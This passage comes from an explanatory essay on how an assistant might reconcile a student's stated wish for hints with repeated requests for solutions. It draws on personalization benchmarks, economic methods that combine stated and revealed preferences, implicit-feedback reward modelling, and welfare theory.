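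Puech and colleagues tested their approach on simulated students who each asked 24 questions. For every question, the system picked two of six teaching styles, including a Socratic guide, a worked-examples tutor and a concise cheat sheet. GPT-6 Luna played each student from a written profile and chose between the two answers. It agreed with two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the two agreed with each other. The new algorithm, CODuel, uses patterns from earlier students as its starting point for each new one. Compared with showing random pairs, it reduced the avoidable gap between the answers students saw and the best ones available by 44% to 48%. The researchers estimated which answers were best from the simulated students' choices, so showing the Socratic guide to a student who keeps picking the cheat sheet counts as a loss, even if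 the student would have learned more from it.

### Inferring motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with a case much like the student's, in which a user wants to master a subject but has ChatGPT do their homework. They argue that current systems repeat such behavior because they model what users do and ignore why.

The software takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days, and a language model turns these into factual observations. Another model finds observations that recur or conflict, groups them, and proposes a motive for each group. It then repeats the process on the motives from different days to find which hold more generally. One observation can support several motives. In one example, a student uses AI for a computer science course, shows curiosity about the subject, and has a newspaper article due. The system infers that she loves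 learning but has too many commitments, and the assistant reserves study time in her calendar.

Nine people rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the inferred motives as more revealing of who they were than statements from an existing method (1.17 against −0.37). They also rated the motives as somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated only statements about themselves, so we can't tell how many of the motives would have seemed just as true of somebody else.

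Another 12 people rated 140 actions proposed by two versions of an agent. One version used the inferred motives, and the other used only the details of the task. For someone preparing a doctoral presentation, the task-based agent offered to outline it, while the motive-based agent offered to simulate the committee's questions. On a seven-point scale, the motive-based proposals scored higher for addressing people's underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84), and both sets scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that an assistant could consider a longer-term aim without being less helpful in the short term. But the participants judged only proposals, and the study did not measure whether anyone learned more.

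For our student, such an agent might notice that the requests for solutions come late at night and suggest starting an hour earlier. To make that suggestion, it has to treat the wish to learn as the real need and the requests as an obstacle. A language model makes that judgment while grouping the observations, and it can be wrong. One participant learned that cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and asked, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He agreed about the tension but did not think it was a problem. Another participant said several statements about her were skewed because the software had watched her only during spring break. A student observed only in exam week might get an equally distorted profile.

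### Users who have not formed a preference

The student may also have written a poor instruction because they had not yet formed a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) criticize the common assumption that users can say what they want if an agent asks (*Beyond expert users*). Someone buying their first hiking boots can name a price but has no opinion on lug depth until somebody explains that it affects what terrain the boots can handle. For other features, people know what they like only when they see examples.

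In a small study of 25 people imagining shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation about at least one of ten features. They could then state a preference 85% of the time after examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark, CoShop, around simulated shoppers who behave this way. An agent talks with a shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalog and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by that point. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the right item, so it has to both find that item and help the shopper recognize it.

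| Products | Best model | Preferences the shopper had formed | Right item among the five | Shopper picked the right item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | GPT-5.2 | 46% | 65% | 56% |
| Movies | GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| Books | GPT-4.1 mini | 38% | 21% | 20% |

None of the five models did better than 56% in any domain. The main difficulty was learning the shopper's preferences, not searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. Newer models may well do better, but asking more questions would not be enough, since shoppers can't answer questions about features they don't understand.

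Records of past behavior did not make up for this. When Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models each shopper's purchase or rating history, both did worse in all three domains. Shoppers also formed fewer preferences in those conversations, perhaps because the models relied on the history instead of exploring. Replacing the models' descriptions of items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy from 36% to 46%.

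An assistant that took this approach would show the student several ways of handling one problem, such as a hint, a half-finished solution, and a full solution followed by a new problem. The student could then replace "don't give me answers" with something closer to what they meant. However, CoShop assumes a preference never changes once a shopper has formed it, so it can't test what an agent should do if the student chooses hints and then asks for the answer anyway.

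### What benchmarks count as correct

When companies and researchers test how a model uses written preferences, they usually check whether it follows them. In OpenAI's example, a good reply to a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas suggests vegetarian dishes. According to OpenAI's results, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

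*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test called RealPref, with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Some users state a preference directly. Others imply it through a metaphor or a complaint, or reveal it gradually over several conversations. The test then inserts up to about 245,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated conversation and asks a question that a model is likely to get wrong if it doesn't know the preference. For the student, such a question might be "How do I solve question four?" The natural reply is a solution, but that breaks Sunday's rule, so a hint would count as correct.

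When models choose among four replies in RealPref, they score far above the 25% expected from guessing. When they judge whether a single reply suits the user, their scores are closer to the 50% that guessing would give. Guo and colleagues suspect that models often spot the odd one out among the four replies without knowing the preference. Claude Sonnet 4 rates open-ended replies from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, fit with it and general quality. These ratings fall as preferences become less explicit and conversations grow longer. Reminding the model to consider past preferences helps if the history is short enough for it to handle, but retrieving the five most relevant exchanges works better for longer histories.

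These results measure how well a model finds and applies a preference, but not whether it should apply it. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study conflicting preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. They trained models on the same scenario with opposite preferences and a suitable response to each. When they trained a small Qwen model on only one side of each conflict, it chose correctly 85% of the time for that side and 35% for the other. Training on both sides raised these figures to 88% and 82%. One model can therefore learn to follow either preference well, but in these tests the prompt specified which one.

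If the student took part in each of these tests, the highest-scoring reply would depend on which signal the test's designers had chosen.

| Test | What counts as correct | What would score best for the student |
|---|---|---|
| RealPref and OpenAI's preference test | A reply that fits the stored preference | A hint |
| Wang and colleagues' conflict test | A reply that fits the preference named in the prompt | Whichever the researchers named |
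| Puech and colleagues' tutoring test | The answer the simulated student tends to choose | The solution, if the simulation copies the eight requests |
| CoShop | The last item a real shopper bought or rated highly | Whichever the student last chose |

Some tests include preferences or facts that change. In the shopping part of *AcCoRD* (2026), a simulated user may ask for something that isn't available and accept another option if the agent can't find it. In RealPref, some users are open to something at first but come to dislike it after a bad experience. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT notices when a remembered fact has gone out of date, and ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. In all three, the change is clear from the user or the date. None of them tests a case like that of the student, who broke Sunday's instruction eight times without ever withdrawing it.

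A useful test would give an assistant the same instruction and the same eight requests but vary the evidence around them. In one version, the student complains each morning about having read the answer. In another, they attach finished work to check. In a third, they mention that studying solutions has raised their quiz scores. An assistant that always gave hints or always gave solutions would fail at least one version.

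## How to combine statements and behavior in one estimate

An assistant can use both a user's instruction and the log of their requests. Economists had a similar pair of sources in survey answers and observed trips, and around 1990 several of them began to estimate one set of preferences from both. Cameron (1992), in *Combining contingent valuation and travel cost data*, fitted a single utility function to people's answers in a valuation survey and their actual travel. In transport research, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1989) had already merged railway ticket sales with on-board surveys. The sales figures gave the monthly traffic on each route but didn't show who was traveling. The surveys supplied that information, though with significant errors.

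### A model with shared tastes

*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) describes a study done to help a rail operator that ran 26 trains a day between two districts. Four of the trains had upgraded cars, cost no more to ride than the others, and were always full. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car travelers would switch to rail if it upgraded more trains. Past trips alone could not show this, so the researchers asked travelers how they had made their trip and how they would rank rail, bus and car if the service changed.

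Their model gives each option a utility, or overall appeal, in each source of data. In simplified form:

real choices: U = b·x + c + e

survey answers: U = b·x + d + e/μ

Here x lists features such as travel time and cost, and b contains the weights people put on them, called taste coefficients, which are the same in both equations. The terms c and d cover factors that affect only one source, such as a tendency to favor trains in surveys, and e is random noise. The scale parameter μ lets one source be noisier than the other. If μ is one half, the noise in survey answers is twice as large as in real choices.

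The researchers choose the values of b, c, d and μ that make all the observed choices and survey answers, taken together, most likely. Real choices tie the estimates to how many people actually take the train. The survey covers services that don't exist yet, and it can separate the effects of features that usually vary together, such as time and cost when the longer route also costs more. Morikawa and colleagues based their forecast on tastes estimated from both sources, constants from real choices, and the appeal of upgraded cars from the survey answers. They predicted that running 13 upgraded trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%, while cutting rail travel time by a tenth would add only 0.2 percentage points.

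The estimated value of an hour saved on a business trip was about 1,500 yen from real choices, 400 yen from the survey, and 560 yen from the joint model, although none of the three estimates of the effect of travel time was precise enough to rule out zero. The joint model reproduced existing ridership almost exactly, but the constants taken from real choices guarantee that match, so it does not test the forecast for better trains.

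Taking the constants from real choices makes sense for an operator that wants to predict ticket sales. An assistant that did the same would treat the student's eight requests as the standard and Sunday's instruction as the biased source, but whether that is right is the question it needs to answer.

### Testing whether the tastes match

Researchers can test the assumption that statements and behavior reflect the same tastes. Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams (1992), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities*, studied recreation on lakes and rivers in southwestern Alberta. They had records of 730 real trips, and 413 people each made 16 choices among an imaginary lake or reservoir, an imaginary river or stream, and doing something else.

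Each extra kilometer lowered a site's utility by 0.028 in the model of real trips but by only 0.007 in the survey model. These models measure tastes only relative to noise, so the survey coefficient could be smaller because people minded distance less when answering or because their answers were noisier. Noisier answers shrink every coefficient, so if all the survey coefficients are about a quarter of those for real trips, the tastes are the same and only the noise differs.

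To check this, the analyst fits the two sources separately, then again with tastes forced to be equal apart from scale. If the fit gets much worse, the tastes probably differ. Adamowicz and colleagues could not reject equal tastes but decisively rejected equal noise. Their test of tastes had only two degrees of freedom, far fewer than the model had features, so it did not check each taste separately.

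The rail study does less well. Its published measures of fit give a test statistic of 14.3, above the 11.3 needed to reject shared tastes at the 1% level. This may be partly because the survey half of the model used only bus and car passengers, who each answered up to four times, and the standard test treats each answer as coming from a different person. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, warn of biases in a popular shortcut for joint estimation and compare it with a more flexible model that allows for repeated answers.

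A joint model can produce a value outside the range of the two separate estimates, because it re-estimates every taste at once and the dollar value depends on all of them. For one group of Alberta residents, better river flows were worth $0.46 a trip when estimated from real trips, $4.29 from the survey, and $0.21 from the joint model.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar model to infer what a person wants from several kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. The model uses one set of reward weights for all of them, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), and the reliability parameter β from the tutoring model described earlier plays the same role as μ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that estimating β from real data for each kind of feedback improves the results,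 and that assuming people are more reliable than they are can make the results much worse. A designer who treats every late-night request as a careful choice makes that mistake.

### Dropping the shared tastes

*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier methods for assuming too close a link between what people say and what they do. Its own method uses survey answers only to tell people apart. For example, one job seeker might report a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever it pays, while another reports 90% if the wage is high and 10% if it is low. Both may be exaggerating, but they are clearly different kinds of people.

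Méango and colleagues applied this to the effect of poor health on work. The method compares how often sick and healthy people who gave the same survey answers actually stopped working, then averages the results over all the groups. Comparing sick and healthy people directly could mislead, because they may also differ in other ways, such as how much they value leisure. In an American survey of older people, stated expectations implied that poor health raised the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices suggested a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to that smaller figure.

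An assistant could ask the student how likely they are to finish a problem unaided at 8 p.m. and at 11 p.m. Both numbers may be too high, but the assistant could check what other students who gave the same two answers actually did. This works only if the answers capture the traits that matter, and it requires records from many students. If the answers and the behavior come from different people, the method generally gives only a range.

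### Ten hours or four

A simpler calculation shows how much any combined estimate can depend on the assumed bias. Suppose the student says they want to practice for 10 hours a week, and their behavior implies 4. Treat each figure as a noisy measurement of one underlying wish, with a standard deviation of 4 hours for the statement and 2 for the behavior. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation squared:

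(10 × 1/16 + 4 × 1/4) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) = 5.2 hours.

Behavior gets four times the weight because its standard deviation is half as large. But this assumes that both figures are right on average. If tiredness makes behavior understate the wish by 3 hours, the 4 becomes a 7:

(10 × 1/16 + 7 × 1/4) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) = 7.6 hours.

Each hour of assumed bias moves the answer by 0.8 hours. The standard deviation of the result is about 1.8 hours in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the chance that the assumed bias is wrong. A better calculation would include that uncertainty. If the 3-hour correction has a standard deviation of 3 hours, behavior gets much less weight and the estimate rises to 8.3 hours, with a standard deviation of 2.7 hours.

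The data show only that the two figures differ by 6 hours. The student wants 4 hours if the statement is 6 hours too high, 10 if the behavior is 6 hours too low, and something in between if each accounts for part of the gap. More weeks of the same data would reduce the noise but would not show how to divide the gap. That requires other evidence, such as how long the student practices on days when they start before dinner, and a reason to trust those days more.

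### Using a rare signal as an anchor

Recommender systems have far more data on what users do than on what they say they want. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) studied Twitter's notifications about tweets, which users could dismiss by clicking "See less often". These clicks were rare but explicit. The researchers assumed that nobody clicks the button on a notification they value, so they used the clicks to interpret more common signals.

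Suppose users click the button on 1% of the notifications they open, and half of the opened notifications are worthless to them. Since they never click it on the valuable half, they must click it on 2% of the worthless half. Now suppose they click it on only 0.2% of the opened notifications they linger over. Then about 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%, of these are worthless and 90% are valuable. This assumes that users who open a worthless notification are equally likely to click the button whether or not they linger.

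As well as the anchor, the analyst needs to know how much of the content has value. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They call this part of the method a heuristic that gives a rough estimate.

In their preferred model, users valued 65% of the notifications they clicked on and 95% of those they lingered over for more than 12 seconds. Long activity in the app after a notification was better evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (91%) than if the user was already in the app (64%). But an earlier version of the model, with the same anchor and data, gave a figure of 32% for clicks, which made clicking seem like a bad sign. That version did not account for people often opening a notification before deciding to reject it. The researchers added that link and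 preferred the new model partly because its results were what they expected, so those results are weak evidence that it measures value.

The model estimated a 93% chance that a user valued a notification they replied to. That estimate now looks doubtful, because the 2024 study of X's feeds described earlier found that replies were often objections. The studies covered different parts of the platform several years apart, but Milli, Belli and Hardt themselves note that people may reply out of anger. They recommend checking such estimates against surveys and asking users why they act as they do.

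Platforms can also ask for the anchor directly. The Chinese video app Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of viewers click on the question, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a separate part of the ranking model on these answers, so that the much larger volume of clicks and watch time doesn't outweigh them, and then using it to adjust the main ranking. The paper reports higher satisfaction in online tests. Selection remains a problem, since the few people who answer may differ from those who don't.

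For the student, the anchor might be a remark such as "I wish you hadn't told me". The assistant could learn which requests, such as those made late at night, tend to precede such remarks, and offer a hint first in similar cases. But if the student regrets getting a solution late at night and never says so, the method will count late-night solutions as something the student values.

### Versions for language models

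Several recent methods apply related ideas to chatbots. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users may copy useful code but seldom copy a pleasant conversation. In their model, a user copies a reply only if they like it and are in the habit of copying that kind of reply. If 70% of users like a reply and 20% of those users copy it, there is still a 65% chance that a user who doesn't copy it liked it. If 80% of them copy it, the chance falls to 32%.

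On three datasets, this method recovered people's preferences better than treating every uncopied reply as disliked. On one of them, it explained 52% of the variation in preferences, compared with 15% for the alternative. However, the researchers simulated the copying from existing ratings, using the rule their model assumes. Real logs are harder to interpret because the copying rate alone doesn't show how many users liked a reply. A rate of 14% could mean that 70% liked it and 20% of those copied it, or that 20% liked it and 70% of those copied it.

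In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read replies to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a preference model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. *UPSHIFT* (2026) instead uses the messages people send after a reply. It assumes that users who ask for a change will, on average, be more satisfied with the next reply than with the last one. By that assumption, a student who receives a hint and types "just give me the answer" would be more satisfied with the solution, at least in the short term.

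A later judgment could be a better anchor. The browser tool in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* prompts users to reconsider a reply when it detects a later event that may be related to that reply. For the student, that event might be a quiz on the same material. If the student's judgments after quizzes consistently differ from those made at night, an assistant could use the few later judgments to reinterpret the many nightly requests.

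### What more data cannot settle

All of these methods except that of Méango and colleagues treat statements and behavior as evidence of one underlying preference. If the user has two preferences, the combined estimate may match neither. Suppose the student wants hints on new material and solutions when checking finished work. A model that ignores the difference might estimate that the student always wants half a solution, which is wrong in both situations. A model that includes the situation can avoid this error, but only if its designer recorded the situation. If the student changed their mind after the fifth evening, an average over all ten will still partly reflect what they wanted before.

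Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a deeper problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Here are four explanations that fit the student's requests equally well:

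| What the student wants | How the student chooses |
|---|---|
| Solutions on exactly those eight evenings | Always picks what they want most |
| To avoid solutions on exactly those eight evenings | Always picks what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |
| To learn mathematics | Gives in when tired |

Preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each explanation. The first three explanations are all close to the simplest possible, because each adds only a few lines to a description of the behavior itself. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from their opposites. The sensible explanation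 is probably longer, because it has to specify when tiredness matters and by how much, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

The problem also arises when both explanations are sensible. In the earlier present-bias example, the student valued the task at −1 on Tuesday night because they counted its later benefit of 6 units as only 3. A student without present bias who expects a benefit of only 3 would also value it at −1, so both ask for the solution. On Sunday, only the student with present bias would plan to do the task, but we can use Sunday's instruction to tell them apart only if it was written as a plan. Either student could have written it to look serious.

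The result therefore still applies even if we add statements to the data, because writing an instruction is also something a person does for reasons an observer has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

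Designers need not worry much about the strangest explanations the theorem allows, since nobody would build an assistant that assumes users want the opposite of whatever they choose. The harder cases are those where reasonable people disagree, such as whether a tired student has lapsed or has decided that homework isn't worth the effort. A designer can assume that instructions written calmly are sincere, or that people's choices improve with experience, and then use the data to estimate the rest. If the designer states the assumption explicitly, others can challenge it, and the designer can check how much the estimate changes under a different assumption, as the practice estimate did when it rose from 5.2 hours to 7.6.

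## How welfare is measured when the two disagree

An analyst who calls some of the student's choices mistakes needs a standard of what is good for the student. Economists usually base that standard on people's own choices and express it in money. If a person would pay at most $30 a month for an assistant and the subscription costs $20, having it makes them $10 a month better off. If a change makes someone worse off, economists measure the loss by willingness to accept, the least money the person would take to put up with it. Cost-benefit analysts add up what the gainers from a policy would pay, subtract what the losers would accept, and favor the policy if the result is positive.

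This works only if each person ranks the options the same way regardless of the time of day or the wording of the question. Suppose that on Sunday the student would pay $5 to have solutions locked for the week, but on Tuesday night would pay $5 to remove the lock. An analyst would count the lock as a gain if she asked on Sunday and as a loss if she asked on Tuesday night.

In theory, the most you would pay for a mug and the least you would accept to part with it should be almost equal, since a few dollars hardly change what you can afford. In practice, as Hausman complained, people demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back, while others chose between a mug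 and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. A tight budget can't explain the difference, because everyone could leave with either the mug or the money and nobody had to pay anything.

Such gaps can make the usual welfare calculation give absurd results. Suppose two people would each pay $3 for a mug and demand $7 to give one up. Moving a mug from the first person to the second counts as a net loss of $4, and moving it back counts as another. The analyst therefore records an $8 loss, even though both people end up where they started.

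### Ranking options when choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, whose final version appeared in 2009, proposed a way to rank options that tolerates conflicting choices. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In symbols,

x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

Here X is the set of options on offer, d stands for the conditions under which the person chooses, and C(X, d) is what they are willing to choose. G is the set of situations the analyst counts as relevant to welfare.

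The conditions include the time of the choice and which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating them from features of the options by imagining that a planner makes the decision instead. A red car would still be red, so color is a feature of the option, but "chosen by the student at eleven at night" would no longer be true, so it is a condition.

By this test, requests to check finished work don't conflict with Sunday's instruction about new problems. It is less clear whether requests made when the student is tired do. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare because it changes what food is worth to a person, and tiredness could similarly change what a hint is worth to the student. But if the student meant Sunday's instruction to cover tired evenings too, they have still made opposite choices about the same thing.

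Suppose that all eight requests concerned new problems. The student chose a hint over a solution on Sunday and a solution over a hint on eight evenings. Because the student chose each option at least once when the other was available, neither ranks above the other.

Other comparisons can still be used. If the student always prefers a hint in one message to the same hint spread over six, the short version ranks higher on both Sunday and Tuesday. An analyst could then conclude that a tutor that drags out its hints harms the student, without deciding whether hints are better than solutions.

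The ranking also can't go in a circle, however erratic the choices. Suppose a ranked above b, b above c, and c above a, and the person had to choose one of the three. They couldn't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. Since that leaves nothing to choose, the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking that always respects people's choices in this way can settle more comparisons.

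Even so, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion may settle very few comparisons when someone has present bias and the stakes lie far ahead. Suppose a person counts everything after today at 95% of its value, and two rewards both arrive in 30 days. By their formula, the larger ranks above the smaller only if 0.95³⁰ times its value exceeds 0.95 times the value of the smaller, so it must be worth over four times as much. The threshold is this high because Bernheim and Rangel count every sequence of decisions the person could face. Someone who expects to trade the larger reward away for a treat along the way might sensibly lock in the smaller one today. The student's exam is weeks off, so an analyst who counted every such situation could say little about how to prepare for it.

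When a person's choices conflict, the money value of a gain or loss becomes a range instead of a single amount. If one person gave both of the median answers in the mug experiment, a payment above $7.12 would clearly make up for losing the mug, and one below $3.12 clearly would not. Between those amounts, the answer depends on how the choice is framed. If the conflict is slight, the range is narrow and the ordinary method gives almost the right answer.

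### Grounds for excluding a choice

To rank hints against solutions, an analyst has to drop either Sunday's choice or the evening ones from G. Asking the student on Sunday which should count would not settle the matter, because the answer would be another choice made well before the effort, and whether such choices deserve priority is the point in dispute.

Counting doesn't settle which preference to follow either. Eight requests outnumber one instruction, but a student with present bias would prefer a hint for Tuesday if asked at any time before Tuesday night, so counting moments would favor the instruction. A person may also think most clearly in a situation that rarely occurs.

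Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood what was on offer. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. This does not show that the visitors want to be hit by a car, so the analyst looks instead at what they do when they have noticed the traffic. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from brain research, as in Bernheim and Rangel's work on addiction, but a simple test of knowledge or the person's own statement that they overlooked something is often enough.

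Such evidence could count against either of the student's choices. If the student expected to learn from reading solutions and then fails a quiz on them, the evening requests rested on a false forecast. The same is true of Sunday's instruction if the student expected each problem to take ten minutes and they take fifty. Both choices may be suspect. When most of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound instead. For our student, these might be students who have already taken the exam.

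A student who asks for a solution knowing exactly what they will lose by seeing it has not misunderstood anything. Bernheim and Rangel mention in a footnote that impairments that stop people from carrying out their plans may also be relevant. But it is hard to say whether ordinary tiredness is such an impairment or just a reason to stop working.

They also consider counting only choices in which a person commits to a whole plan at once. For a simple problem of spreading spending over time, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the start. Later points of view count for less because nobody can choose their own past, so no choice reveals what the student on Friday would have wanted done on Monday. This seems to favor Sunday's instruction, but only because the example begins on Sunday. If the student had first opened the assistant on Tuesday night, the same reasoning would favor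 a solution that night and hints every evening after.

### What a mistake costs

An analyst who has grounds to treat some choices as mistakes can estimate what those mistakes cost. Suppose a user overvalues each hour on an app by $2, perhaps because they forget how tired they will be the next day. They will use the app as if each hour cost $2 less than it does. If raising the price by $1 an hour would cut their use by 1.5 hours a week, they are using the app 2 × 1.5 = 3 hours a week too much.

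The loss is less than $2 for each of those hours. The first excess hour is almost worth its cost, and only at the end of the third does the shortfall reach the full $2. It averages $1, so the user loses about $3 a week. In general, if b is the bias in dollars per hour and s is the number of hours by which a one-dollar price rise cuts use,

loss = ½ × s × b².

This assumes that use falls in a straight line as the price rises. The loss grows with the square of the bias, so a bias of 50 cents would cost this user about 19 cents a week, while a bias of $4 would cost $12.

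For the same reason, an average bias can mislead. If half of an app's users have a bias of $4 and the rest have none, the average bias is still $2, but the average loss is $6. Charging everyone an extra $2 an hour would cut the loss for each person in the first group from $12 to $3, leaving aside the money they pay. Each person in the second group would lose $3 by giving up three hours that they had been right to want.

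It is hard to know that b is $2. An analyst might compare people's evening use of the app with the limits they set that morning and attribute the difference to bias, which assumes that the morning limits are right. If the user values those three hours as much as their evening use suggests, cutting them would cost the user $3 instead of saving them $3.

### The ideal adviser and the critics

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a standard that doesn't depend on the person's actual choices. On his view, what is good for the student is what a better-informed version of the student would want the real student to want. This version fully and vividly understands the student's situation and makes no errors of reasoning. It may want different things for itself. If it had already mastered algebra, it would have no use for a hint, but it might still want the real student to get one. In one of Railton's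 examples, a traveler who doesn't realize he is dehydrated craves milk, but his better-informed self would want him to drink clear fluids.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", judge people's decisions against those they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. They aim to make people better off by those people's own judgment. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, because the analyst tries to remove the effects of error from a person's choices and recover their underlying preferences.

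Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always an underlying preference to recover. In one of Thaler and Sunstein's best-known examples, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is in front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still be unable to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If so, he has no reason to rank one above the other, and he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does.

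If a truly rational person must have a ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and an analyst couldn't discover it by studying Joe. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent", trapped inside a shell of human psychology, whose consistent preferences nobody has explained.

Finding an inconsistency in people's choices may tell us little about their welfare. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, regardless of when the snack would arrive. The time of day when someone chooses is no reason to want a particular snack the following week, but knowing this doesn't tell us whether the worker would be better off with a Mars bar or an apple.

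Daniel Hausman, a philosopher whose account Infante and colleagues examine at length, has offered one reply in defense of purification. He treats a preference as a judgment that takes in everything the person considers relevant. He regards satisfied preferences as evidence of well-being, not as what it consists of, and would purify preferences only to improve that evidence. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden responded to Hausman in *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledging that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized.

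*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defense of purification. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly about whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that purification can rest on structural rationality, without assuming a flawless agent inside the real person. An analyst could then point out that the student wants to pass the exam, believes practice is necessary and keeps avoiding it. This seems right, but the student could also restore consistency by caring less about the exam.

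Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, households often fail to choose the cheapest of several tariffs for the same electricity, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Their objection is much stronger where people have to weigh one good against another. The student's case involves both kinds of question. An ideal adviser would know how much someone learns from reading a solution, because that is a matter of fact. But there may be no answer to how much sleep an extra mark on the exam is worth until the student settles on one.

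Bernheim and Rangel don't need to assume an inner agent, because they define welfare by choices and accept that the resulting ranking may have gaps. But Infante and colleagues point out that excluding suspect choices is also a form of purification, and that it ranks options only where the remaining choices agree.

### Reported well-being

Researchers can also use large surveys to ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole, or whether they felt happy during the past week. The answers offer a third criterion, besides what people say they want and what they choose. Bernheim finds it intuitively appealing to think of welfare as well-being, but he thinks attempts to measure it directly face serious conceptual difficulties. One is that it is unclear whether people try to maximize what the surveys measure.

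In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people which of two options they would choose and which would give them a happier life. In one scenario, the options were a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed only six. Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Answers from students at Cornell University show that the disagreements were not just random errors.

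| Decision between A and B | Chose A but expected to be happier with B | Chose B but expected to be happier with A |
|---|---|---|
| A practical career (A) or following a passion (B) | 35% | 3% |
| More income (A) or more sleep (B) | 23% | 1% |
| A selective college (A) or a more sociable one (B) | 22% | 3% |
| Saving the airfare (A) or going home for Thanksgiving (B) | 12% | 5% |
| An apple (A) or an orange (B) | 2% | 3% |

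The researchers used the fruit choice to check their method, since they could think of little besides enjoyment that would matter to it. The career, college and Thanksgiving decisions were among four based on decisions that students had listed as important in their lives. In those four, expected happiness matched choice less often, and other considerations explained more. Across all the decisions, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status each helped predict what people chose, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor by far.

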